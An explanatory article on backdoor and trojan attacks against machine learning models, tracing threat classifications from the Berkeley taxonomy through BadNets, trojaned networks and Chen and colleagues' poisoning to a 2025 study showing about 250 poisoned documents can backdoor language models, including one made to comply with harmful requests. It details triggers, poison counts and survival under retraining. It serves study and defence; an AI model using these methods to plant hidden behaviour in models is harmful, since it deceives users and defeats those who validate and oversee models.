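# Backdoor and trojan attacks as a category in machine learning threat classifications

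## How were attacks on machine learning classified before 2017?

A backdoor attack, or trojan attack, plants hidden behaviour in a machine learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only when an input carries a trigger, a pattern or property that the attacker chose. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every sign correctly except stop signs with a particular sticker, which it reports as speed limits. Backdoored neural networks drew wide attention in 2017. Since then, people who compile lists of threats to machine learning have disagreed about how to classify the attack. Some file it under data poisoning, in which attackers alter or add training data to make the trained model serve their ends, while others give it its own class.

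A group at the University of California, Berkeley, began classifying attacks on machine learning in 2006. One of its categories fits a backdoor fairly well, but the group's assumption about who trains the model makes the fit imperfect.

### Training, validation and triggers

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. In a neural network, the function depends on many adjustable numbers, most of them called weights. To train the network, the trainer takes correctly labelled examples, uses a loss function to measure how far the network's predictions are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to make the total loss small. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it is hard to work out from the weights, so users test the network on labelled examples kept out of training (the held-out validation set). They accept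 the network if it gets enough of them right.

Training a large network is expensive, so many users avoid it. Some have a cloud provider train the network, while others download a pretrained model and adapt it to their own task by transfer learning. They either refine the existing weights or keep the early layers and retrain only the last few. Whether they outsource the training or download a model, users end up with weights from a third party, and validation is their main check on those weights.

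The word "backdoor" comes from ordinary software. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a traditional backdoor as malicious code that gives an attacker extra privileges, for instance by accepting a password of the attacker's choice, while the system behaves normally for everyone else. A backdoor in a neural network works similarly, but it can be contained entirely in the weights, with no suspicious code to find.

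An attacker could make a network that reads handwritten digits misread a 7 as a 1 whenever the pixel in the bottom right corner is bright. The bright pixel is the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019), which first circulated in 2017, used this trigger on digit images. In a made-up example, if the network reads 9,900 of 10,000 ordinary test digits correctly, its clean accuracy is 99%. If someone brightens the corner pixel in 1,000 images of a 7 and the network reads 950 of them as a 1, the attack success rate is 95%. An attacker needs both numbers to be high, but the user can measure only clean accuracy, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger.

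According to the documentation of TrojAI, a software toolkit for generating trojaned models to study, a trigger can be a mark added to an image or something that exists naturally in the world. A natural trigger must be present only when the attacker wants the hidden behaviour.

Researchers mostly use "trojan" and "backdoor" interchangeably for neural networks, although the words differ in ordinary computer security, where a trojan is a harmful program disguised as a useful one. *A Survey on Neural Trojans* (2020) defines its subject as hidden malicious functionality that a trigger pattern activates, which also describes a backdoor. "Backdoor" is the standard word, and "trojan" appears mainly in the names of papers, programmes and frameworks.

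### Three axes, built for spam filters

The Berkeley scheme first appeared in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which set out three properties of an attack. Much the same group revised it in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) and again in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011). They had in mind spam filters and intrusion detectors, which sort events into harmful and harmless and often retrain on fresh traffic, some of which comes from the attacker.

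| Axis | Positions on it | Where a backdoor falls |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker influences training through the training data. Exploratory: the attacker leaves training alone and works on the finished model. | Causative |
| Security violation | Integrity: harmful inputs pass as harmless. Availability: errors make the system unusable, usually because it blocks harmless inputs. Privacy (added in 2011): the attacker extracts confidential information from the model. | Integrity |
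| Specificity | Targeted: the attacker cares about one input or a small set. Indiscriminate: any of a broad class of inputs will do. | Targeted, more or less |

Without the privacy entry, the axes give eight classes. The typical exploratory attack is what researchers now call evasion, in which, for example, a spammer rewords a message until it gets past a filter that nobody has tampered with. Later work kept using the influence axis. For example, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), a paper on corrupting training data, adopts the Berkeley group's split between causative and exploratory attacks.

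The 2006 table already had a cell for attacks like backdoors (causative, integrity, targeted), with the entry "Permit a specific intrusion". The 2010 version illustrates it with a spammer who wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and knows that the filter looks only at which words occur. The spammer first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" After retraining on them, the filter treats those words as innocent and lets the real pitch through. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign begins, and it works less well for words like "Viagra" that already strongly indicate spam.

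Barreno and colleagues gave concrete examples for this cell, including the "red herring" attack that Newsome and colleagues published in 2006 against Polygraph, a program that learns signatures of computer viruses. The attacker adds spurious features to every malicious sample that Polygraph will train on, so it learns signatures that require those features. The attacker then drops them, and the virus goes through. This resembles a backdoor in reverse, because the attacker gets in when the planted feature is absent. In the "correlated outlier" attack, also by Newsome and colleagues, the planted features cause a false alarm wherever they appear in harmless traffic. That looks even more like a trigger, although the attack harms availability and the inputs that set it off belong to innocent people.

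Huang and colleagues report measurements for a third case, an attack on a detector that learns the normal pattern of traffic across a backbone network and flags unusual surges. The attacker injects extra traffic, or chaff, along the route that a later denial-of-service attack will use, so that the detector comes to accept large swings there. An attacker who could see only the local traffic raised the chance of evading detection from 3.67% to 28% by adding chaff that increased average traffic on the links by 10%. In a slower variant, the attacker adds a little more chaff each week, and the detector accepts more of it each time it is retrained. The resulting blind spot differs from a backdoor because it has no secret trigger, so anyone who sends a surge along that route is more likely to evade detection.

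A backdoor still fits its cell imperfectly. The Berkeley definitions of integrity and availability use two classes, harmful and harmless, and Barreno and colleagues left the extension to more classes for later work. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign has not classified a harmful input as harmless, because "harmful" is not one of its labels. The backdoor counts as an integrity attack only under a looser definition, in which the attack produces a wrong answer that the attacker wanted.

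The term "targeted" causes more confusion. The Berkeley group used it to describe which inputs go wrong, on a spectrum from one chosen message to a broad class. A backdoor falls somewhere between the two because it can affect any number of inputs, as long as they carry the trigger. Gu and colleagues call an attack targeted when the attacker specifies the output, and untargeted when any wrong answer on a triggered input is enough. Both usages are still in use, and an attack can be targeted in one sense but not the other.

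### The honest trainer

The Berkeley papers also describe attacks as a game. In the causative version, the defender first chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker then chooses one procedure for contaminating the training data and another for contaminating the test data. The defender's algorithm trains a model on the contaminated training data, the model runs on the contaminated test data, and each side is scored on the results.

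The two procedures suit a backdoor well, since the first plants it and the second adds the trigger. Huang and colleagues remark that a causative attacker can coordinate the two. But the attacker cannot interfere between the training data and the model. The defender picks the algorithm, the algorithm runs as intended, and the defender deploys the result. The game does not cover someone who trains the model dishonestly, edits the weights afterwards, or uploads a doctored model for others to download.

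The attacker's control over the data is also limited, and Huang and colleagues offer two ways to model it. The attacker can either insert a small number of examples with any content, as with spam, or alter any of the examples but only slightly, as with network traffic. Huang and colleagues left attacks by insiders who tamper with the harmless examples for future work.

Barreno and colleagues considered an attacker with arbitrary control over all the training data. They found it hard to see how the learner could then learn anything useful, though they pointed to strategies that make such an attacker's task harder. Their doubt makes sense if the attacker wants the model to fail. But an attacker planting a backdoor wants the model to perform well, since users would discard a bad one, and would use full control of the data to teach it the intended task and one extra behavior.

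The theory of the time had a similar gap. The 2010 paper surveys several results, including a 1993 bound by Kearns and Li. If a learner must get its error rate down to ε, an attacker who controls a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent this once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 10%, that is about 9% of the data. But this error is an average over inputs from the ordinary distribution, where triggered inputs hardly ever occur by chance, so a backdoored network can comfortably meet the target and count as a success.

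Gu and colleagues call the older assumptions sensible for models such as spam filters, which take so little computation to train that their owners had little reason to outsource the work. They drop those assumptions because deep networks take enough computation that users do outsource the training.

### Auror: poisoning that shows

Some early work on attacks against deep learning still assumed that the trainer was honest. *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) studies a system in which many users train a network together without pooling their data. Each user calculates weight changes from private examples, adds noise to protect privacy, and sends the result to a server, which combines the contributions into one model. Some users are malicious, but always fewer than half. The server may try to learn about users' data, but it carries out the training correctly.

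In the main experiment, 30 users each held 2,000 images of handwritten digits. A malicious user picked a source digit and a target digit, kept only the images of the source digit, copied them until there were 2,000, and labelled them all as the target. The attack uses no trigger, and if it works, the finished model misreads the source digit. The study ran the attack for every pair of digits and then for two pairs of German traffic signs. Below, "success" is the share of source images that the model gives the target label. Falls in overall accuracy are measured from 86% for digits and 84% for signs.

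| Malicious users | Digits, average over pairs | Cyclist-crossing sign read as wild animals | 20 km/h sign read as 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% success, 9-point fall | 31% success, 2-point fall | 26% success, 2-point fall |
| 20% | 91% success, 16-point fall | 18% success, 3-point fall | 17% success, 6-point fall |
| 30% | 96% success, 24-point fall | 79% success, 9-point fall | 61% success, 10-point fall |

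Gu and colleagues cite this work as showing that an attacker who poisons 10% of the data can make a target class fail 99% of the time. The paper's abstract makes the same claim, but its introduction gives the figure as "up to" 99%, which is more accurate because the results at 10% depended heavily on the pair of digits. The model misclassified a 0 as a 6 in 94% of cases but a 4 as a 0 in only 3%. The average was 65%, and the rate did not exceed a third for either pair of traffic signs.

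Gu and colleagues add that validation would probably expose such an attack. They are surely right about the digits, where a nine-point fall in accuracy is hard to miss and anyone who checked the results digit by digit would see that the model fails badly on one of them. The traffic signs are a less clear case. One failing class out of 43 barely changes the average, so a user who checked only overall accuracy might attribute a two-point fall to chance. Checking each class separately would still reveal the failure, because the misclassified images are ordinary pictures of signs, which a validation set contains.

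In 2006, Barreno and colleagues had suggested that a defender could detect causative attacks by testing the system on a special set of known intrusions, variants of them and random points nearby, and treating an unusual number of misses as a sign of tampering. They called their proposed defences speculative. This one depends on the defender guessing roughly which inputs the attacker cares about. That is easy when the attack mislabels digits, since there are only ten, but the defender has no basis for a guess when the attack uses a secret trigger.

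*AUROR* is named after its defence, which needs no test set. The server groups users by the contributions they send and discards those who repeatedly fall into a suspicious minority. In the experiments, the defence identified every malicious user when they made up 10% to 30% of the total, and the final model lost at most 3 points of accuracy. But the server runs the filter, so a dishonest server could leave it out.

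### A trojan from 2013

Geigel (2013) published a proof of concept for a "neural network Trojan", which, at least as described, resembles a trojaned network more closely than any other attack before 2017. The attacker trains a network with a compromised dataset and modified code, and encodes a malicious payload into the weights alongside the data for the network's legitimate task. A specific input triggers the interpretation of that data as payload. Geigel tested the attack with synthetic payloads and an existing binary one.

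As in later backdoor attacks, the tampering happens during training, the weights carry the hidden content, and a particular input triggers it. The attacker also has far more power than in the Berkeley game. In a later thesis on trojans for unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, Geigel describes the new problem as harder because the attacker "does not control most of the environment". This suggests that in the first version the attacker was assumed to control most of it.

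But Geigel's attack has a different purpose from later backdoors. It hides malware in the network so that the attacker can run code on the victim's machine, and it matters little to the attacker whether the network misclassifies its inputs. A later backdoor is meant to make the network give wrong answers, and the software around the network can be free of malicious code. That is presumably why *A Survey on Neural Trojans* traces its subject to 2017, when Liu and colleagues embedded hidden functionality in a network by adding a few malicious samples with a trigger pattern to its training data.

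## What did the first trojaned networks do?

In 2017, four groups described ways to plant a backdoor in a neural network. Chen and colleagues call the other three attacks concurrent with and independent of their own. The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker controls. An attacker may run all of the training, have a finished model but none of its training data, or only be able to add a few images to someone else's training set.

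### The attacker trains the network

Gu and colleagues considered an attacker who trains the network for a user. The user tells the trainer how many layers the network should have, their sizes and how each neuron transforms its input, and the trainer sends back weights. The user accepts the network only if its accuracy on the validation set reaches a required level. That level might come from the user's knowledge of the task, a simpler model the user trained, or a service agreement with the trainer.

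Write f_adv(x) for the label that the attacker's network gives to an input x, and f_hon(x) for the label that an honestly trained network would give. Let P(x) equal 1 if x carries the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let l(x) be the label that the attacker wants for x. The attacker has to meet two conditions:

- The accuracy of f_adv on V is at least a*.
- For every x with P(x) = 1, f_adv(x) = l(x) and l(x) ≠ f_hon(x).

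The attacker has to meet the first condition without seeing V. This condition also limits the choice of trigger, because a pattern that appeared often in ordinary images would lower the accuracy on V. The second condition compares the network's output with that of an honestly trained network, not with the true label, because a sticker on a road sign can make an honestly trained network misclassify the sign too, and the backdoor doesn't cause mistakes that such a network would have made anyway. In practice no attack works on every triggered input, so Gu and colleagues report how often theirs does.

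The attacker may add training examples with any labels, change settings such as the learning rate, or even set weights by hand, but has to keep the architecture the user asked for. Without that restriction, the attacker could easily add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first one's answer. Because the architecture is fixed, one network has to do both jobs. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training on poisoned data would find weights that do both.

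BadNets began with MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, on which a network trained only on clean images was 99.5% accurate. The researchers copied a random share of the training images, added either a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the same corner of each copy, gave the copies the labels they wanted, and trained a network on the originals and copies together. That corner is dark in the original images, so no clean image contains the trigger by accident. In some runs the training error did not settle until the researchers changed the step size or the batch size, which an attacker can do only with control of training.

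In the simplest version of the attack, the trigger makes the network label one digit as one other digit. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs with the single-pixel trigger. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. On triggered images, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The "all-to-all" version, which makes the network label each digit as the next one up, is harder because the network has to recognise both the digit and the trigger and combine them. That network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, against 0.50% for the network without the backdoor, and failed to give the attacker's label on 0.56% of triggered images.

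The attack still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set. For MNIST that is roughly 6,000 images, which would be a lot for an outsider to insert unnoticed, but an attacker who trains the model doesn't need to keep the number small.

The second experiment used a more realistic system, which finds and classifies traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. Gu and colleagues trained it on 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They digitally pasted a trigger about the size of a Post-it note onto the lower part of the sign. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower. Each backdoored network was meant to classify a stop sign with the trigger as a speed-limit sign.

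| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues say in their introduction that such backdoors reduce accuracy on clean inputs by less than 1%. This holds for the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and a user who required an accuracy (a*) of 88% would have rejected that network. The averages also hide a larger drop on speed-limit signs, which was 12 points with the bomb. A user who checked each class separately might have noticed this if they knew roughly how well a network without a backdoor should do on those signs.

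In a variation of the attack, the backdoored network was supposed to give a random wrong label to any sign with the trigger, a yellow square. Gu and colleagues tested the honest network on signs with the same sticker, and its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the sticker causes some errors without a backdoor. The backdoored network's accuracy on such signs was 1.3%, which is too low for the sticker alone to explain. Its accuracy on clean signs was 86.4%, 3.6 percentage points lower than the honest network's, a drop that Gu and colleagues call marginal.

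They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is thin evidence because they tested one sign on one occasion, but it shows that a trigger planted with digital pictures can also work as a physical object.

Gu and colleagues found parts of the networks that had specialised in detecting the trigger. In the digit networks, some first-layer filters responded to the trigger's bright pixels. The sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues later used these neurons when they tested whether the backdoor survives transfer learning.

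In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) gave similar powers to a vendor who sells a trained network. Their network reads handwritten digits, and the trigger is a 4 in a computer font. The trigger is a whole image of a kind the buyer does not expect, rather than a mark on an ordinary image. They added 864 printed 4s to 60,000 MNIST images and trained ten networks, one for each label the vendor might want. One of these labels was 4, which is the correct label for a printed 4. On average, the printed 4s produced the chosen label 99.2% of the time, and accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.77%, compared with 97.97% without the trojan. When the buyer retrained the network on 12,000 clean images, the trojan's success rate fell to 5.9% and accuracy fell by about 2 points.

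### The attacker has only the finished model

People who publish trained networks often keep the training data private, so an attacker who wants to alter a published network has its weights but not the data to retrain it. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, describes an attack that works without that data. The group, mostly at Purdue University, presented the work at a security conference in February 2018, though Chen and colleagues had already cited it in 2017. The attacker downloads a network, changes its weights and publishes the altered version. The attack has three stages, which are easiest to follow for a network that recognises faces.

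The first stage produces the trigger. The attacker chooses its shape and position, such as a small logo in a corner of the picture, but not its colours. The attacker then picks a neuron inside the network that the pixels in that region can easily influence. Liu, Ma and colleagues choose the neuron whose incoming weights have the largest sum of absolute values. An optimisation procedure then sets the colours, gradually adjusting the pixels inside the shape to make that neuron respond as strongly as possible. In one test, this raised the chosen neuron's value from 0 to 107, while the same procedure had no effect on a neuron picked at random.

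In the second stage, the attacker makes substitutes for the missing training data. The attacker starts with an average of many faces from an unrelated public dataset and adjusts its pixels until the network identifies it as a given person with near certainty. A smoothing step removes specks that the network might otherwise learn as features. The attacker repeats this for every person the network can recognise. The pictures mostly look nothing like those people, but retraining on them preserves the network's accuracy about as well as retraining on real photographs would.

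The third stage retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output. The training set includes each substitute picture twice, once plain with its own label and once stamped with the trigger and labelled as the person the attacker wants to impersonate. Retraining strengthens the path from the neuron to the target label. It also weakens other connections to that label, which keeps the network from misclassifying ordinary faces as the target.

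Lacking the original training data therefore limits the attacker. Gu and colleagues could use any sticker they liked, whereas Liu, Ma and colleagues found that a logo chosen in advance hardly works. Such a logo has a small effect on many neurons, and strengthening all of them enough to produce the target label disrupts the network's normal behaviour. As a shortcut, Liu, Ma and colleagues also tried continuing to train the published network on public photographs stamped with the trigger. The resulting network recognised 99% of stamped photographs from the public set as the target, but only 36% of stamped photographs from its original data. This training changes the weights too little to override what the network had already learned about the people in the original data.

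Liu, Ma and colleagues applied the full attack to five networks. "Outside data" in the table means data they collected separately from the datasets that came with each model.

| Network | Loss of accuracy on ordinary data | Success on stamped original data | Success on stamped outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 2.6 points | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 3 points | 100% | 100% |
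| Age from a photograph | 0.2 points | 100% | 100% |
| Attitude of a sentence | 3.5 points | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| Driving in a simulator | None (steering error stays at 0.018) | Steering error rises to 0.393 | Not tested |

Liu, Ma and colleagues report averages of 2.35% added test error and 96.58% attack success on original data stamped with the trigger. These averages can cover only the four classifiers, because the driving network outputs a steering angle rather than a label, and they score it by squared error. They trained the driving network to steer slightly right whenever the trigger, a roadside billboard, came into view, and the simulated car eventually left the track.

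The averages also depend on the trigger's size and transparency. When a square trigger on the face network covered 4% of the picture, it worked on 71.5% of stamped original photographs, and ordinary accuracy fell by 22.8 points. When it covered 10%, the attack worked every time with no loss of accuracy. Success fell from 98.8% with an opaque square to 36.2% with one that was 70% transparent. An attacker who wants a less noticeable trigger may therefore have to accept a weaker backdoor.

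Liu, Ma and colleagues ran everything on a laptop and claim the attack can trojan a very complex network within a day. Their timings support this for four of the five networks. Generating the substitute pictures for the face network took 5,000 minutes, about three and a half days, which is still short compared with the weeks or months they give for training such networks from scratch.

A trojaned network can score better than the original. The attacker can include a public benchmark's data in the retraining, so that the network does well on the data a careful user is likely to test it on. Trojaned versions of two well-known image classifiers, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, beat the originals by 2.7 and 0.3 points this way. Liu, Ma and colleagues did not upload these versions anywhere, so it is plausible but untested that users would have preferred them.

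The researchers also retrained the last two layers of the trojaned age-recognition network to recognise gender. It classified 76.2% of ordinary faces correctly, but only 56.0% of faces stamped with the trigger. A network without the trojan, retrained in the same way, scored 76.7% on ordinary faces and 74.8% on stamped ones. The trigger therefore still reduced the trojaned network's accuracy, even though the new task no longer included the attack's target label.

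The attack leaves a trace. The trojaned face network's mistakes were concentrated on the target label, while the clean network's mistakes were spread almost evenly. A user with enough labelled photographs could check for this pattern without knowing the trigger. Liu, Ma and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence but leave its development to future work.

### The attacker adds a few images

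Chen and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know the network's architecture or training data and can't alter the training process. The attacker can only add a few labelled images to the training set. They have in mind an insider on a data collection team, for instance at a company that uses face recognition instead of badges to open doors. They call this a "backdoor poisoning attack", after its goal (a backdoor) and its means (poisoned data).

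Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who has a target label, a secret key, and a rule that turns the key into a set of inputs. The attacker wants a high attack success rate, such as above 90%, without reducing the network's accuracy on clean inputs. The key can be a single image or a pattern that the attacker can add to any image. For both kinds of attack, they trained a face recognition network called DeepID from scratch on the same data, around 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They counted a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85.

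When the key is a single image, the attacker makes five copies of a photograph of a face, changing each pixel value at random by up to 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. The copies look identical to a person. The attacker labels all five as somebody else, the target, and adds them to the training set. Chen and colleagues did this ten times with different faces and targets. Each time, the network assigned the original photograph and 20 fresh noisy copies to the target. The poisoned networks' accuracy on clean test images ranged from 97.50% to 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for the unpoisoned network.

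The attack had a 100% success rate with five images, but the network only had to link one picture, with slight variations from faint noise, to the wrong name. The experiment does not show that a new photograph of the same person, taken on another day, would be misidentified in the same way.

A pattern is more useful to an attacker because anyone who knows it can use it. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of adding one:

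- **Blending.** The attacker mixes a picture k into the whole photograph x, so that the result is αk + (1 − α)x, where α is between 0 and 1. The mix can be weak in the training images, to avoid notice, and stronger when the attacker uses the backdoor. With an image of random noise as the pattern, 115 poisoned images at α = 0.2 gave a success rate of 97.43% when the attacker later used α = 0.5.
- **Accessories.** The attacker pastes an opaque pair of glasses onto each face. With a medium-sized pair, 57 poisoned images were enough for a success rate of around 90%.
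- **Blended accessories.** The glasses are faint in the training images and opaque at test time. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 images gave more than 90%.

The claim in the paper's abstract that around 50 samples suffice is based on these results. But the choice of pattern matters a great deal. With large black-framed glasses instead of the purple sunglasses, 57 blended images produced a success rate of just 7.25%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 images, every pair of glasses they tried had a success rate above 90%. Wearing the wrong glasses never activated the backdoor, which matters to an attacker who wants to be the only person able to use it.

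The comparison with 600,000 images also makes the poison look more diluted than it was. The dataset averages about 470 images per person, so five poisoned images are around 1% of those labeled with the target's name, and 57 are more than 10%. To keep the classes balanced, Chen and colleagues drew 90 images of each person in each of 450 passes through the data, so the network would have trained on a typical poisoned image dozens of times.

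Chen and colleagues also tested real glasses. They photographed each of five friends from five angles, first in a pair of sunglasses and then in a pair of reading glasses. To test one person, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, plus some digitally edited images, so the network had never seen the test person's face. With sunglasses, the attack reached 100% success for two of the five people after 40 poisoned samples in total, but was still below 100% for the other three after 200. Reading glasses worked less well, but with 80 samples the attack succeeded for everyone from at least one angle.

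Pretraining on clean data gave only uneven protection. Chen and colleagues took VGG-Face, a network other researchers had trained on a separate set of faces, and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data. Poisoning the data with five copies of a single photograph still worked every time. The blended purple sunglasses now needed 1,154 images to pass 90% attack success, but the random noise pattern needed just 11 to reach 99.86%.

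### Does a larger training set need more poison?

Chen and colleagues used one training set, so their results don't show whether the attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of samples. The difference is very large for a large language model, which learns from text that developers mostly collect from the public web and split into short pieces called tokens. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens for each of the model's parameters (mostly weights), so a model with 13 billion parameters would train on 260 billion tokens. Earlier work on poisoning this text assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For this model, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 150,000 documents as long as the poisoned ones in the next study.

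Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, inserting 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

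Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and they treated an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

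With 250 documents, the increase passed 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest's, yet the backdoor was about equally strong in both. It also appeared at a similar point in training, after the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

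Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same training step. They suspect that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, but they did not test this.

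The number of poisoned samples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that adapts a model to particular uses. The backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attacker needed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave a similar result.

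This is good evidence for measuring poisoning by the number of poisoned samples instead of their percentage of the training data, at least for models up to 13 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence that 250 poisoned documents would compromise a finished commercial model, and Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and they leave open whether more complex ones need more data. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the training that turns a raw model into a helpful and harmless assistant. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it.

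The number 250, like Chen and colleagues' 57, depends on the trigger, the behaviour and how the network trains. But if the required number stays roughly flat while training sets grow, larger models become easier targets, because an attacker has more places to put the same few documents.

The table sets the attacks side by side.

| Work | What the attacker controls | Method | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
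| Gu and colleagues | All of training, but not the architecture | Train on extra triggered images with chosen labels | Bright pixels on digits; a sticker-sized picture on road signs | 0.56% error on triggered digits (all-to-all); 90.3% to 94.2% of triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
| Liu, Xie and Srivastava | All of training, as the vendor | Add 864 trigger images to 60,000 digits | A 4 in a computer font | 99.2% success |
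| Liu, Ma and colleagues | A finished model, with no training data | Derive a trigger from a neuron, rebuild training data, retrain some layers | A computed stamp, sound, phrase or billboard | 96.58% average success on stamped original data across four classifiers; the simulated car left the track |
| Chen and colleagues, single image | 5 training samples | Add noisy copies of one photograph under another person's name | That photograph, with slight noise | 100% success in ten runs |
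| Chen and colleagues, pattern | About 50 training samples or more | Add faces that carry the pattern, labelled as the target | Glasses, a cartoon or random noise | About 90% with 57 samples for the best glasses; 7.25% for the worst |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents in the pretraining text | Add documents in which gibberish follows a phrase | The phrase | Gibberish on cue in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters |

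## Why were backdoors framed as a supply chain problem?

The attackers in the 2017 papers all work between the raw data and the person who uses the finished model. Gu and colleagues called the route by which users find, download and retrain a model the model supply chain, by analogy with the supply chain of a physical product. In this view, anyone who handles the model could be an attacker, whereas the Berkeley group had assumed that the trainer was honest.

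Users relied on other people because a training run could take weeks on many processors, and according to Gu and colleagues, few individuals or businesses could afford to own that many. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rented out computing power. Two days before the 2017 deadline for NIPS, the largest machine learning research conference, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors (GPUs) reached its maximum of $144 an hour, which suggests that many researchers were trying to rent one. Reusing a model cost even less, since a pretrained image network could give state-of-the-art results on a new task after a few hours of training on one GPU.

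*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) matches the steps of producing a model to those of producing ordinary software. Training data correspond to the outside code that a program depends on, training to building the program, and the trained model to the finished product. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) divides the parties into dataset providers, model providers, hubs that host the files, and users. The table combines the two accounts with the attacks that Gu and colleagues describe.

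| Step | Whom the user must trust | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The people who gather, label and host the data | Someone adds poisoned examples, or takes over an expired web address that a dataset links to |
| Training | The trainer, the trainer's staff and the makers of the training software | The trainer plants a backdoor, or an insider interferes |
| Publishing | Everyone with access to the publisher's account | Someone uses leaked login credentials to upload a model in the publisher's name |
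| Hosting | The repository and the server that holds the file | Someone changes the download link or swaps the file |
| Downloading | The network connection, and the name on the listing | Someone replaces the file on its way, or an impostor's model passes for a well-known one |
| Retraining | Nobody new, if users do it themselves on their own data | The backdoor survives |

Some of this has already happened. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite news reports from October 2024 that the Chinese technology company ByteDance fired an intern for interfering with its model training. They also cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models. Some of the site's users can change hundreds of models.

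### From US signs to Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues tested whether retraining a downloaded model removes a backdoor. They took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained it on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. They kept the convolutional layers, which pick out features such as edges and shapes. They trained the last three layers, which turn those features into a label, from scratch, with five classes of sign instead of three.

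The attacker's aim also has to change, because someone who uploads a US sign network does not know what classes a later user will want and so cannot choose in advance which wrong label the network should give. Gu and colleagues count the attack as a success if the retrained network does well on clean signs and badly on signs with the trigger.

| Network after retraining on Swedish signs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered signs | Gap |
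|---|---|---|---|
| From an honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 points |
| From the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| From the backdoored network, strengthened (k = 20) | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |
| From the backdoored network, strengthened (k = 100) | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 points |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by about 11 points more than the honest network's, and the backdoored network still classified most triggered signs correctly. The averages don't show that the trigger also reduced the honest network's accuracy on warning signs, from 68.1% to 50.8%, so much of the damage on those signs came from the sticker and not from the backdoor.

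The backdoor survived because the user kept the layers that contained it. The neurons that responded only to the trigger in the US network did the same in the Swedish one. To strengthen the attack, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of those neurons by a factor k before the user downloaded the network.

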